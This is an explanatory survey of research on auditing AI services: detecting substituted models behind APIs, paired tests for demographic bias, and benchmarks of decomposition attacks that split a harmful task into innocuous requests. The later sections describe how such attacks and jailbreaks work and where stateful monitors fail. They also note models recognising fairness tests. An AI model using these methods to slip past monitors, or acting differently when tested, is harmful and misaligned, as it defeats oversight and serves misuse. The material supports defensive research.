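An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated to tolerate the same range of honest settings, had no power on the short answers. The table also shows that the new method, with longer answers, never detected the previous release when the developer served it, although it detected the same release from another provider 69% of the time. Detection can therefore depend as much on how a provider runs a substitute as on which model the substitute is.

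A customer who wants a refund would also like to know how many requests went to the wrong model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, estimate this by asking for random numbers or strings, since each model has its own habits when it tries to be random. They first measure how often the advertised model and the suspected substitute give answers that are untypical of the advertised one. Call these shares a and q, and let f be the share among the API's answers. The estimated fraction is

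ε = (f − a) / (q − a)

If the shares are 2%, 42% and 14%, the substitute handled about 30% of the requests. If the substitute is unknown, setting q to 100% gives the minimum fraction it handled, here about 12%. In tests on commercial models that the method could tell apart reasonably well, it detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false positive rate of 1.7%.

### Models without a trusted copy

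Only the company that owns a closed model can run a trusted copy, so an auditor checking a reseller can use the owner's official API as the reference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and audited three of them in depth.

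The main check, a fingerprint, matched each endpoint's answers to the closest model in a database. Eleven of 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a separate trial with known substitutions, the fingerprint missed 5% of them and wrongly flagged 3% of cases without a substitution, while Gao and colleagues' test missed 18.67% and wrongly flagged 4.67%.

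Cost-cutting plausibly explains the GPT-5 endpoints but not all eleven. Four matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so some of the mismatches may be routing mistakes or fingerprinting errors. A correct match also did not guarantee normal performance. The fingerprint identified Gemini-2.5-flash correctly at all three services, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% through them, compared with 83.82% through Google's API.

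An auditor can compare an official API's current outputs with its earlier ones, even though the API can't serve as the reference for an audit of its owner. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the replies. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. None of the four providers they asked confirmed a change; two did not reply, and two said they could not share details. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model APIs, reveal token probabilities.

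A later method from the same group needs only the text that the API returns. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), the auditor looks for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the reply. When the server always picks the most likely token, tiny numerical fluctuations change which one that is, so both appear across repeated requests. Even a slight change to the model tends to break this near-tie, and one of the tokens disappears. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a notice from Together AI, which had started redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Despite the notice, a customer's program that kept using the old name would have received answers from the new model.

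Hourly monitoring of this kind costs about 50 cents per endpoint per year, and the auditor stores only answers to its own test prompts, not anyone's conversations. Like pinning a tool description, however, this monitoring detects only changes, so it misses a substitute that the provider was already serving when monitoring began.

### Innocent causes

A test that rejects P = Q shows that the answers differ but not why. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights with the same settings on the same hardware and changed only the inference engine, the software that runs the model. One small reasoning model scored 78.47% on a set of maths problems with the reference engine and 61.87% with another. In such a model, a tiny rounding difference can change one token early in an answer and so change the rest. Some engines also have different default settings.

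Hidden instructions have a similar effect. *AgentProv* (2026) looked for them by comparing each provider's reported input token count with the auditor's own. Five of nine endpoints reported more tokens than the auditor had sent, a sign that the provider had added a system prompt. Gao and colleagues' test rejected all five, so those rejections may reflect the added instructions instead of a different model. Perfect equality may also be too strict a standard. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared providers that offered the same model, found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs, and attributed them to quantization and low-level software.

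One response is to choose tests that ignore differences caused by deployment. *KBF* (2026) compares each model's most likely answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge, and changes in deployment seldom alter those answers. This suits an auditor who wants to prove substitution, but a customer whose application has stopped working may care just as much about the differences these tests ignore. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected the bugs. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, though nobody had intended to replace the model.

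### Providers that recognise a test

A dishonest provider can send suspected test prompts to the model it advertises and everything else to a cheaper one. Gao and colleagues' Wikipedia prompts all begin with the same instruction, so a simple filter could recognise them. Wu and colleagues note that a provider can defeat any fixed public set of prompts by keeping a list of them, and that keeping the set secret only delays this, because the provider sees every prompt the auditor sends.

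There are two main defences. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like normal traffic and sends each one only once. The auditor generates many answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the named model, scores them all, and finds where the API's answer ranks among them. If the API serves the model it names, every rank is equally likely. In Mei and colleagues' comparison, however, this test also had no power against 10% substitution. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) generates new paraphrases of everyday questions for each audit, so a list of old prompts is useless to the provider. A determined provider could still train the substitute to imitate the real model's answers to that type of question.

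### Evidence from the hardware

A cooperative provider could prove which model it runs, but cryptographic proofs are still too slow. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* cites a system that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, is more practical.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how a provider could show customers which weights it is running while keeping the weights secret. The provider runs an open-source server program inside a confidential virtual machine, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. The hardware's signed evidence includes a hash of the server program. Once running, that program hashes the weights it has loaded and adds the result to the evidence. Customers can read the source code to confirm that the program reports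 the hash correctly, so they can trust the hash without seeing the weights. NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs support this kind of isolation.

For an open model, anyone can hash the published weights and compare the result with the hash the API reports. For a closed model, the owner could publish the hash, or customers could check that they all receive the same one. Comparing hashes would replace collecting hundreds of test answers, and it would detect even mild quantization.

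The evidence has to cover more than the weights, since a hidden system prompt would leave their hash unchanged. It also has to be tied to the customer's own connection, or a provider could show evidence from a machine running the named model while another machine answers the requests. A shadow API that resells a closed model has no weights to hash, so its customers would need evidence from the model's owner and an encrypted connection that the reseller cannot intercept.

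## An assistant that treats different people differently

A customer who doubts an API can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy, but someone who suspects that an assistant gives worse answers to people like them sees only their own replies. If the assistant advises a woman to ask for a salary of $144,000, the advice may seem sound until she learns that it suggests $150,000 to a man with the same job and experience. An employer usually has the data to compare what it offers men and women, as Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) point out in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, but a candidate can't see the advice that an otherwise identical candidate received.

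### The paired test

The standard way to find unequal treatment is a paired test. An auditor writes two versions of a request that differ only in a cue about who is asking, sends each version many times and compares the average outcomes. Economists have long used the method on employers. In a 2004 experiment, fictitious job applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

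The cue can also be a statement about the user. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) put a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before each request, in eight versions that varied age, gender and nationality. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares stated identity with dialect as a cue. Dialect is harder to test because rewriting a question in another dialect changes its words, so a difference in the answers may come from the wording rather than from any assumption about the writer.

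Replies vary by chance, so the auditor needs enough of them to tell a real gap from luck, as in the two-sample tests of APIs. Suppose one group gets a poor answer 10% of the time and another gets one 11% of the time. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of replies needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The square brackets contain the chance variation, here 0.09 + 0.0979. With a squared gap of 0.0001, the formula gives about 14,700 replies per group, and smaller gaps need far more.

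| Rates of poor answers | Replies needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,700 |
| 10% and 10.5% | about 58,000 |

A user who sent ten requests a day would need four years to collect 14,700 replies, and would still have data for only one of the two groups.

Matching the requests can lower these numbers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had models screen pairs of fictitious job applicants who were identical except for their names. The test counts only the pairs in which the two applicants got different decisions, because a pair with the same decision gives no evidence of which name the model favours. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the decisions differed in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. The applicant with the white-sounding name succeeded in 953 of these, and the other applicant in 443. An unbiased model would split such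 pairs about evenly and would almost never produce a gap this large by chance.

When so few pairs differ, roughly 4,500 pairs are enough to detect a gap of one percentage point. The number stays this low only if the chatbot answers consistently. Gao, Jiang and Yan set the models to give their most likely answer every time. A chatbot that picks its words at random may treat two identical users differently by chance, which adds noise.

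### OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues studied whether ChatGPT's replies changed with the user's name, which was available to it in about 15% of chats at the time. They took 1.1 million opening messages from real chats, removed personal details, and generated new replies as if the user had a typically female or male name, or a name associated with a particular ethnic group. They used only opening messages because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

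Another model, GPT-4o, then compared the replies in pairs. For gender, it had to decide whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. The researchers hid which reply belonged to which name. In an earlier version that revealed this, GPT-4o labelled nearly any difference as harmful.

Some pairs match a stereotype by chance. Suppose a chatbot suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of the pairs, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse will happen. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this example.

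OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) explains that the researchers saw the trends GPT-4o found, but not the underlying chats. Human raters checked GPT-4o's judgements using only public conversations. They agreed with it about 90% of the time on gender but much less often on race, so the study's findings on race are less reliable.

On a random sample of requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Requests for a story produced the highest rate, at more than 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of replies by gender or race. No user would notice a rate of 0.1%, but it would still mean 1,000 stereotyped replies per million.

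OpenAI still uses a version of this test. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, it used more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. It divided the score by ten to estimate the rate of bias in ordinary use, because it judged the prompts to be about ten times as difficult as normal traffic. The prompts reflect an older model's weaknesses, so this estimate could be wrong for a new model with different ones.

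### Advice on pay and decisions about applicants

In their main experiment, Born and colleagues sent four models 80,000 requests for salary advice for job candidates with equal qualifications, signalling gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest average gap, at $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at $15,915.

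The recommendations also varied a great deal within each gender. The gap between men and women ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, depending on the model. Even at 0.56, if the figures follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would get a higher figure than a randomly chosen man about 35% of the time, so two friends who compared their advice could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow such advice, so the effect on actual pay is unknown.

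Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 models on hiring decisions. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names, by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender, but in the pay study it advised men to ask for more than women. A model that passes a test of hiring decisions can therefore still give unequal advice.

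*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no clear bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers sent 40,726 requests for a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, changing only the names between groups. In 36 planned comparisons, about two would reach the 5% significance level by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter standard, which none met.

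The value of such a null result depends on how small a gap the test could have detected. To find out, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the rankings of emergency patients. Their analysis measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. With extra data on hiring, they ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants of more than about a twentieth of a position. Their rankings of borrowers and patients were too imprecise to rule out a penalty several times that size.

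The models could also detect when they were being tested. When asked to rank four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races, they tied all four every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, since they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, but a test that always ends in a tie can't reveal a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on requests that mixed applications of different quality, which the models identified as fairness tests only 2% of the time.

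### When a difference is wanted

The main objection to these audits is that people often want an assistant to adapt to them. Eloundou and colleagues found that stories written for users with female names more often had a female main character, which many of those users may like. An assistant that puts parental leave near the top of a woman's list may also be predicting what she wants. Born and colleagues accept that women may, on average, value flexible work more than men do.

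One way to avoid this dispute is to measure outcomes that nearly everyone judges the same way. Hardly anyone wants a less accurate answer or a lower salary target. The ranking of parental leave is harder to judge, because ranking it high helps some people and misdirects others.

For these harder cases, Born and colleagues argue that the models had no information about anyone's family or preferences. Economists call it statistical discrimination to apply a group's average to someone who has expressed no preference, even if the average is accurate. The researchers also asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The differences in the models' advice to men and women closely followed these ratings. Stereotyping would produce this pattern, but so would accurate prediction if people's real preferences follow the same roles. An auditor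 could tell these apart by giving both candidates the same stated preferences, since any remaining gap could not be a guess about what they want.

*ConMem* (2026) examines personalisation one memory at a time. It compares replies generated with and without a stored fact about the user, using a model as the judge. A change counts as useful if it is relevant and the user's history supports it, unnecessary if it is mild but irrelevant, and a risk if it over-generalises or invades the user's privacy. This method can expose a stereotype drawn from a single memory, but it can't show whether another user would have received a better answer, because the judge is given only one user's history.

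### The privacy cost of auditing real traffic

A paired test with invented users needs no personal data. OpenAI's study used real messages, but it did not need to know the senders' gender or race because the researchers supplied the names. But real groups also differ in how they write and what they ask about, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing the name on a message can't reveal how an assistant responds to those differences.

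*Dialect vs Demographics* summarises earlier research in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B gave less accurate and less truthful answers to users whose short biographies described weaker English, less education or an origin outside the United States.

To measure how well an assistant serves different groups of real users, a provider has to sort those users by traits that should not affect how the assistant treats them. It can ask users about these traits, but many may not answer. It can also infer them. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that language models can often work out a person's gender or occupation from their writing. A provider that did this would hold sensitive guesses about people who never disclosed those traits, including people it had treated fairly.

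Wrong guesses also make the audit less sensitive. Suppose two groups are equal in size and the provider assigns 20% of each to the other. If these errors are unrelated to the quality of the answers, a real gap of one percentage point will be measured as 0.6 points. Detecting it would take about 41,000 replies per group instead of 14,700.

Real requests don't come in matched pairs. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, Black applicants at first seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the two groups had been assigned different applications. Comparing scores on the same applications reduced the gap to 0.01. An auditor of real traffic faces this problem with every comparison, and correcting for it requires more information about what each person asked.

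To compare how often two groups get poor answers, the provider needs to keep only the number of replies and the number of poor answers for each group, and it can delete the individual labels. But a person or a program must first read the conversations. A model can do this and report only totals or trends, as Anthropic's Clio system does for usage in general. Stronger privacy protection may itself create unequal treatment. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* warns that it can weaken personalisation most for underrepresented users, about whom a system already has little information.

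### How memory complicates paired tests

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's memory contains facts that users ask it to keep and others that it selects itself. After months of use, no two people share the same context. An auditor can still change the user's name to test for unequal treatment, but other memories may mention a pregnancy, a place of worship or a daughter's school. If the auditor keeps those memories, the model still has cues about who the user is, but changing them may remove facts that ought to affect the answer.

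Memory can also increase differences in treatment. Eloundou and colleagues found about twice the rate of harmful gender stereotypes when ChatGPT had the user's name in its memory as when the name was in Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested the emotional understanding of 15 models with invented user profiles in their memory. The profiles significantly changed the performance of 11 models, nearly always for the worse. Several of the stronger models also performed differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users who faced economic or social barriers.

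Invented profiles keep the comparison controlled, but they may not resemble the memories that build up over months of real use. OpenAI could replay a request with a real user's memories, but outsiders could not fully reproduce the memory feature through the API, as Eloundou and colleagues noted in 2024. Outside researchers can ask people to donate their ChatGPT data. From a donated history, they can learn what the assistant stored about one person, but they still have to construct a comparable user who differs only in the trait they want to test.

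## A harmful task split into harmless requests: what the benchmarks show

When one person splits a harmful task into harmless requests, the records all belong to one user, so the provider could in principle read them together, whereas an auditor looking for unequal treatment has to compare answers given to different people. Since 2025, researchers have built several benchmarks to measure how much an attacker can achieve by splitting a task this way and whether reading the requests together exposes the attack.

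In the usual form of the attack, the user has access to two models. A strong commercial model has the necessary knowledge but refuses harmful requests. A weaker open model with its safety training removed will attempt anything but often fails. The weak model turns the task into questions that look innocent, the strong model answers them, and the weak model uses the replies to work out the final answer. Two groups described versions of this attack in 2024. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt argued that people can misuse a combination of models even if each one is safe, and Glukhov and colleagues studied how forbidden information leaks through answers that each seem acceptable.

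Brown and colleagues objected in 2025 that these early tests could not show how much an attacker gains from splitting a task. Strong models did not refuse the example tasks Jones and colleagues published, and they answered the questions Glukhov and colleagues used. Splitting those questions into pieces produced less accurate final answers than asking them directly.

### Questions that are both forbidden and hard

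Brown and colleagues measure the attacker's gain as misuse uplift:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. If the tasks are easy, r_weak is already high, so r_attack can't be much higher and the measured uplift is small. If the strong model doesn't refuse the tasks, the attacker has no reason to hide anything, and researchers can't use those tasks to test whether a monitor would detect a hidden attempt.

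Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a test built by Brown and colleagues, uses only questions that strong models refuse and weak models get wrong. To produce candidates, GPT-4.1 rewrote questions from an existing multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge to make them more dangerous. The researchers kept 4,042 on which three strong models that rarely refuse gave the same answer, treating this agreement as evidence that the answer was correct. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 refused 1,227 of these. The researchers then removed the questions that two weaker open models could answer, which left 50 on biology. The same process produced 15 on cybersecurity.

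The table gives the share of the biology questions that an attacker answered correctly with help from five of the strong models. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it would normally refuse.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
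| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-5 scored 1.3% when asked directly because refusals count as wrong answers. The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored close to 25% alone, so GPT-5 added about 25 percentage points, not the nearly 50 a reader might infer from the table. All five strong models date from 2024 or 2025.

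The models refused many of the supposedly harmless pieces. GPT-5 answered only 48% of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42%. A provider could notice a user who gets that many refusals, even if it didn't know what task the pieces were part of.

Uplift also depends on how good the attacker's own model is. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, answered 73% of the questions without help. Help from GPT-5 did not improve that score, and help from Gemini 2.5 raised it to 85%. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points with help from GPT-5, but partly because it had refused many of the questions when working alone. An attacker can remove such refusals with modest retraining. An uplift figure therefore goes out of date whenever a better open model appears.

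### Finding the pieces among other requests

Brown and colleagues next tested whether a monitor could detect the pieces of a split question. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Llama Guard 3, a small model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

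The researchers deliberately made this comparison hard. The "safe" prompts were also pieces of questions about hazardous biology and computer security, taken from the older test that models answer without objection. The detector therefore had to separate two sets of technical questions on similar subjects, as it would for a provider whose customers include many scientists.

The researchers next judged users instead of individual prompts. They simulated histories of 10 to 400 requests, in which the pieces of a user's harmful task were mixed with unrelated harmless requests. A monitor that read only the most recent requests did well when about half the requests were pieces of the harmful task. When the pieces were rarer, most had left the monitor's window before it could connect them.

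The stateful defence instead scores every request as it arrives and keeps each user's 30 most suspicious ones in a buffer. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, then evaluates those 30 together to determine whether to block the user. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86.

Attackers still had the advantage, because catching most of them meant flagging many harmless users. With one harmful request in every 100 and the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 13% of the buffer monitor's flags were correct. That was far better than the 1.5% for judging prompts separately, but it still meant about seven false alarms for every real one. (Brown and colleagues label the remaining 87% a "false positive rate", but it is the share of flags that were wrong, which is different from the share of harmless users who were flagged.)

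The buffer also relies on the pieces looking slightly more suspicious than ordinary requests. A piece that reveals nothing on its own, like one of Shamir's shares, would never enter the buffer. For the defence to work, the provider must also be able to connect a user's sessions, which is harder if an attacker spreads the requests over several accounts.

### A monitor that receives the right requests

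Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, were much more optimistic, calling it "surprisingly easy" to guard against such attacks. They built DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models, each with a version split into steps that look harmless. The split tasks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They then added a small monitor that reads all the requests so far whenever a new one arrives. It had a defence success rate of 93%, better than Llama Guard 4 and o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by half.

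The two papers seem to conflict because they gave their monitors different jobs. The monitor of Chen, Joshi and colleagues reads one task from beginning to end. In the agent part of DecomposedHarm, a harmful task has three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. The researchers also tested a harder version with unrelated requests mixed in. According to Pramod and colleagues, every second request in that version was unrelated, so half of what the monitor read still belonged to the attack. The simplest monitor that Brown and colleagues tried also worked well at that proportion.

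The buffer monitor had to find the relevant requests before it could evaluate them. If seven pieces of a harmful task are spread among 400 requests, there are about 300 trillion ways to choose seven requests, so no monitor can check every combination. It has to use a shortcut, such as keeping only the most suspicious requests, and any shortcut can discard a piece that matters.

The tasks also differ. Many of the pieces in DecomposedHarm are actions whose purpose is fairly clear, such as an agent logging in with someone else's password. The pieces in Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses are factual questions that a student might also ask. The 93% is therefore good evidence that a lightweight monitor can recognise an attack within one conversation or agent run, but much weaker evidence that it can do so across a user's whole history.

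### When the monitor should raise the alarm

A monitor can also recognise an attack at the wrong moment. Pramod and colleagues test for this with a benchmark of about 6,200 records of agents at work. It includes 582 harmful split tasks and 583 harmless ones from DecomposedHarm. It also includes a second version of the harmful tasks, with unrelated requests mixed in, and a separate set of attacks in which a tool's output contains malicious instructions.

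For each harmful task, the researchers define a harm window. It opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent carries out the user's final goal. In one record of 72 messages, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, says at message 25 that it will send it, and sends stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. It doesn't open at message 14 because an unsent draft does no damage. An alarm at message 71 would be too late to stop the agent from sending the data.

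Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. The results below come from four of them, all running on the open model Gemma 4. The thresholds allow a false positive rate of up to 10%.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful tasks caught | First alarm inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, after every message | 96% | 17% |
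| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that a model picked from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

The high rates in the middle column support the claim by Chen, Joshi and colleagues. Small models also performed well here, and even one with 2 billion parameters reached an AUC of at least 0.90 when it read the whole conversation.

The 78% in the first row is more surprising, because that monitor caught most of the harmful tasks without any context. In each of those tasks, at least one of the agent's messages looked suspicious by itself. The monitor that read everything still caught many tasks that the stateless one missed, but the benchmark contains fewer failures visible only across interactions than its size suggests.

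Nearly all the alarms outside the window came too early, though it is debatable whether that is a mistake. Chen, Joshi and colleagues give a monitor credit for any alarm up to the request that makes the harm possible, and a provider may want to stop an attacker early. Pramod and colleagues object that an early alarm interrupts the agent before it has done anything wrong. Many of the 21 early alarms they inspected concerned preparatory steps, which an honest user might also take, and in one case nothing harmful had happened at all. The choice of scoring rule therefore depends on what an alarm triggers, since blocking an account needs stronger evidence than starting a quiet review.

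The monitors also flagged many refusals. The researchers made copies of the harmful records in which the agent declined to take the first harmful step. On most of the models tested, monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The agent had done nothing harmful, so the user's requests must have triggered the alarms. A provider looking for dangerous users might want such alarms, but one trying to stop harmful actions would waste time on them.

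### Whether newer models refuse the pieces

GPT-4o's poor result might simply reflect its age. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested agents from 2025 and 2026 on DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying an audit log or altering an invoice. The agent works in a test environment with a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat system. Another model splits each task into about six steps. The agent receives each step in a new conversation, with no memory of the earlier ones, so the steps are connected only by what they have changed in the environment.

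| Agent | Year | Refused the whole task | Refused any piece | Completed the split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 2025 | 88% | 6% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 90% | 6% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 93% | 9% | 64% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2025 | 24% | 2% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 94% | 17% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 96% | 15% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3 | 2026 | 90% | 6% | 53% |

Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 16% of the tasks when it received them whole. GLM-5.3 completed 3%, and the other five completed none.

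The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused more of the split tasks than the companies' older models did, and completed fewer. Refusals account for only a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and a quarter of Claude Opus 5's, so safety training does not explain the whole improvement. In the rest, the agent tried to do what the user asked and made a mistake. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to overthinking. If they are right, a later version that makes fewer mistakes could complete more of these attacks.

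An agent with no memory of the earlier steps can hardly be expected to recognise the plan. Kothamasu and colleagues also checked whether the steps looked harmless to dedicated safety filters. Three of these filters, each reading one step at a time, labelled about 97% of the steps benign. If the flagged 3% fell at random, the chance that a six-step task contained at least one of them would be

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%

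A provider that stopped every task with a flagged step would therefore still let through about five in six.

An agent's harmful actions leave a complete record in the environment where it acts. A company whose agent has falsified an audit log still has the database, files and chat messages, and can examine them together even if the AI provider keeps nothing. The factual questions in Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses leave no such record, because the attacker uses the answers elsewhere.

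### Campaigns rebuilt from threat reports

In *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026), the pieces also arrive in separate sessions, but the benchmark provides a way to reconnect them. It is based on public reports of 24 cyberattack campaigns. Investigators directly observed attackers using language models in 13 of them. In five more, the evidence is indirect or comes from malware that nobody saw in use, and in the other six, nobody has confirmed that AI played a part. The researchers wrote the requests themselves from these reports, with 4 to 16 pieces per campaign, and made 100 variations of each.

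They then revised the pieces until a model that judges one prompt at a time accepted them, and ran them in a sandbox to confirm that together they did what the attacker wanted. The researchers acknowledge that they selected the data to pass single-prompt screening, so the failure of such screening on this data is not evidence against it. The more useful question is whether the tool records show that the pieces belong together.

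Their detector draws a graph in which every tool call and every result is a point. It links points that belong to the same session, mention the same file or internet address, or have nearly identical arguments. A classifier then labels each point using information about its neighbours. The results are F1 scores, which combine recall R with precision P, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

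The best version of the detector scored 0.956 on all campaigns together, but between 0.06 and 0.81 on single campaigns. For each single-campaign test, Mehta and colleagues combined that campaign's events with all the harmless events in the test data. The detector wrongly flagged roughly 5% of the harmless events every time, so campaigns with few events got low scores.

The lowest score, 0.063, was for a campaign that used Gemini to profile people in the defence industry. If the detector caught every event in that campaign, the formula gives a precision of only about 3%. This is Axelsson's base-rate problem, and it would be worse on a real service than in the benchmark.

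The high overall score may also partly reflect the classifier learning to tell real tool records from invented ones, since it relies on features such as tool names, byte counts and errors. The malicious records came from agents that used tools in the sandbox, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the harmless records, including the tool outputs. In the first version, each harmless task had only one session, which made the two sets almost trivial to tell apart. The researchers then matched the number of sessions and the size of the outputs, but they acknowledge that other differences may remain.

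The test and training data also overlap in content. The researchers trained the detector on 70% of the samples and tested it on the rest. All 24 campaigns appear in the test results, so the detector was almost certainly trained on other variations of each one. Leaving whole campaigns out of training would be a fairer test of how well it works against a new attacker.

### Who decides what is harmful

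None of the five benchmarks uses a provider's real traffic, and models made many of the judgements in them. In Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a question counts as harmful if Claude refuses it. But Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, so Anthropic and Google evidently set different limits on what their models will answer. The answer key depends on agreement among three models, one of which also wrote the questions. If all three give the same wrong answer, the benchmark marks it as correct.

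Pramod and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 find the first harmful action in each of 1,164 records labelled harmful. It found none in 105 of them. When a model from another company rated 40 of the records, it chose the same message as Opus in 27. The disagreements were mostly about whether an action was harmful at all, so part of a monitor's poor timing score may reflect uncertainty about the right answer. All the agents' replies to the split tasks came from a single Gemma model, which had been given the attacker's goal. To check whether this gave the attack away, the researchers regenerated 50 records without telling Gemma the goal. A monitor that read the whole conversation caught 40 of them, compared with 42 of the original versions, so giving Gemma the goal made little difference for that monitor.

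DecompBench has the most reliable grading. For three quarters of its checks, a program inspects the environment afterwards, for example to see whether a particular row is in the database. GPT-4o judges the rest, and it agreed with a human on 91% of a sample. The benchmark's weak point is its claim that the pieces are harmless, which depends mainly on the three safety filters. Those filters are similar to the ones a split attack is meant to get past, so their approval shows only that the pieces are hard to flag. One person checked a sample of 150 and mostly agreed with the filters.

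### Whether the attacker needed the help

Answering a split request does little damage if the attacker could have found the answers elsewhere. Of these benchmarks, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses addresses this most directly, because its uplift score subtracts what the weak model can do alone. But its filter tested the questions on two open models and did not include a web search, so some of the 50 biology questions may be too hard for a small model but easy for someone with a textbook.

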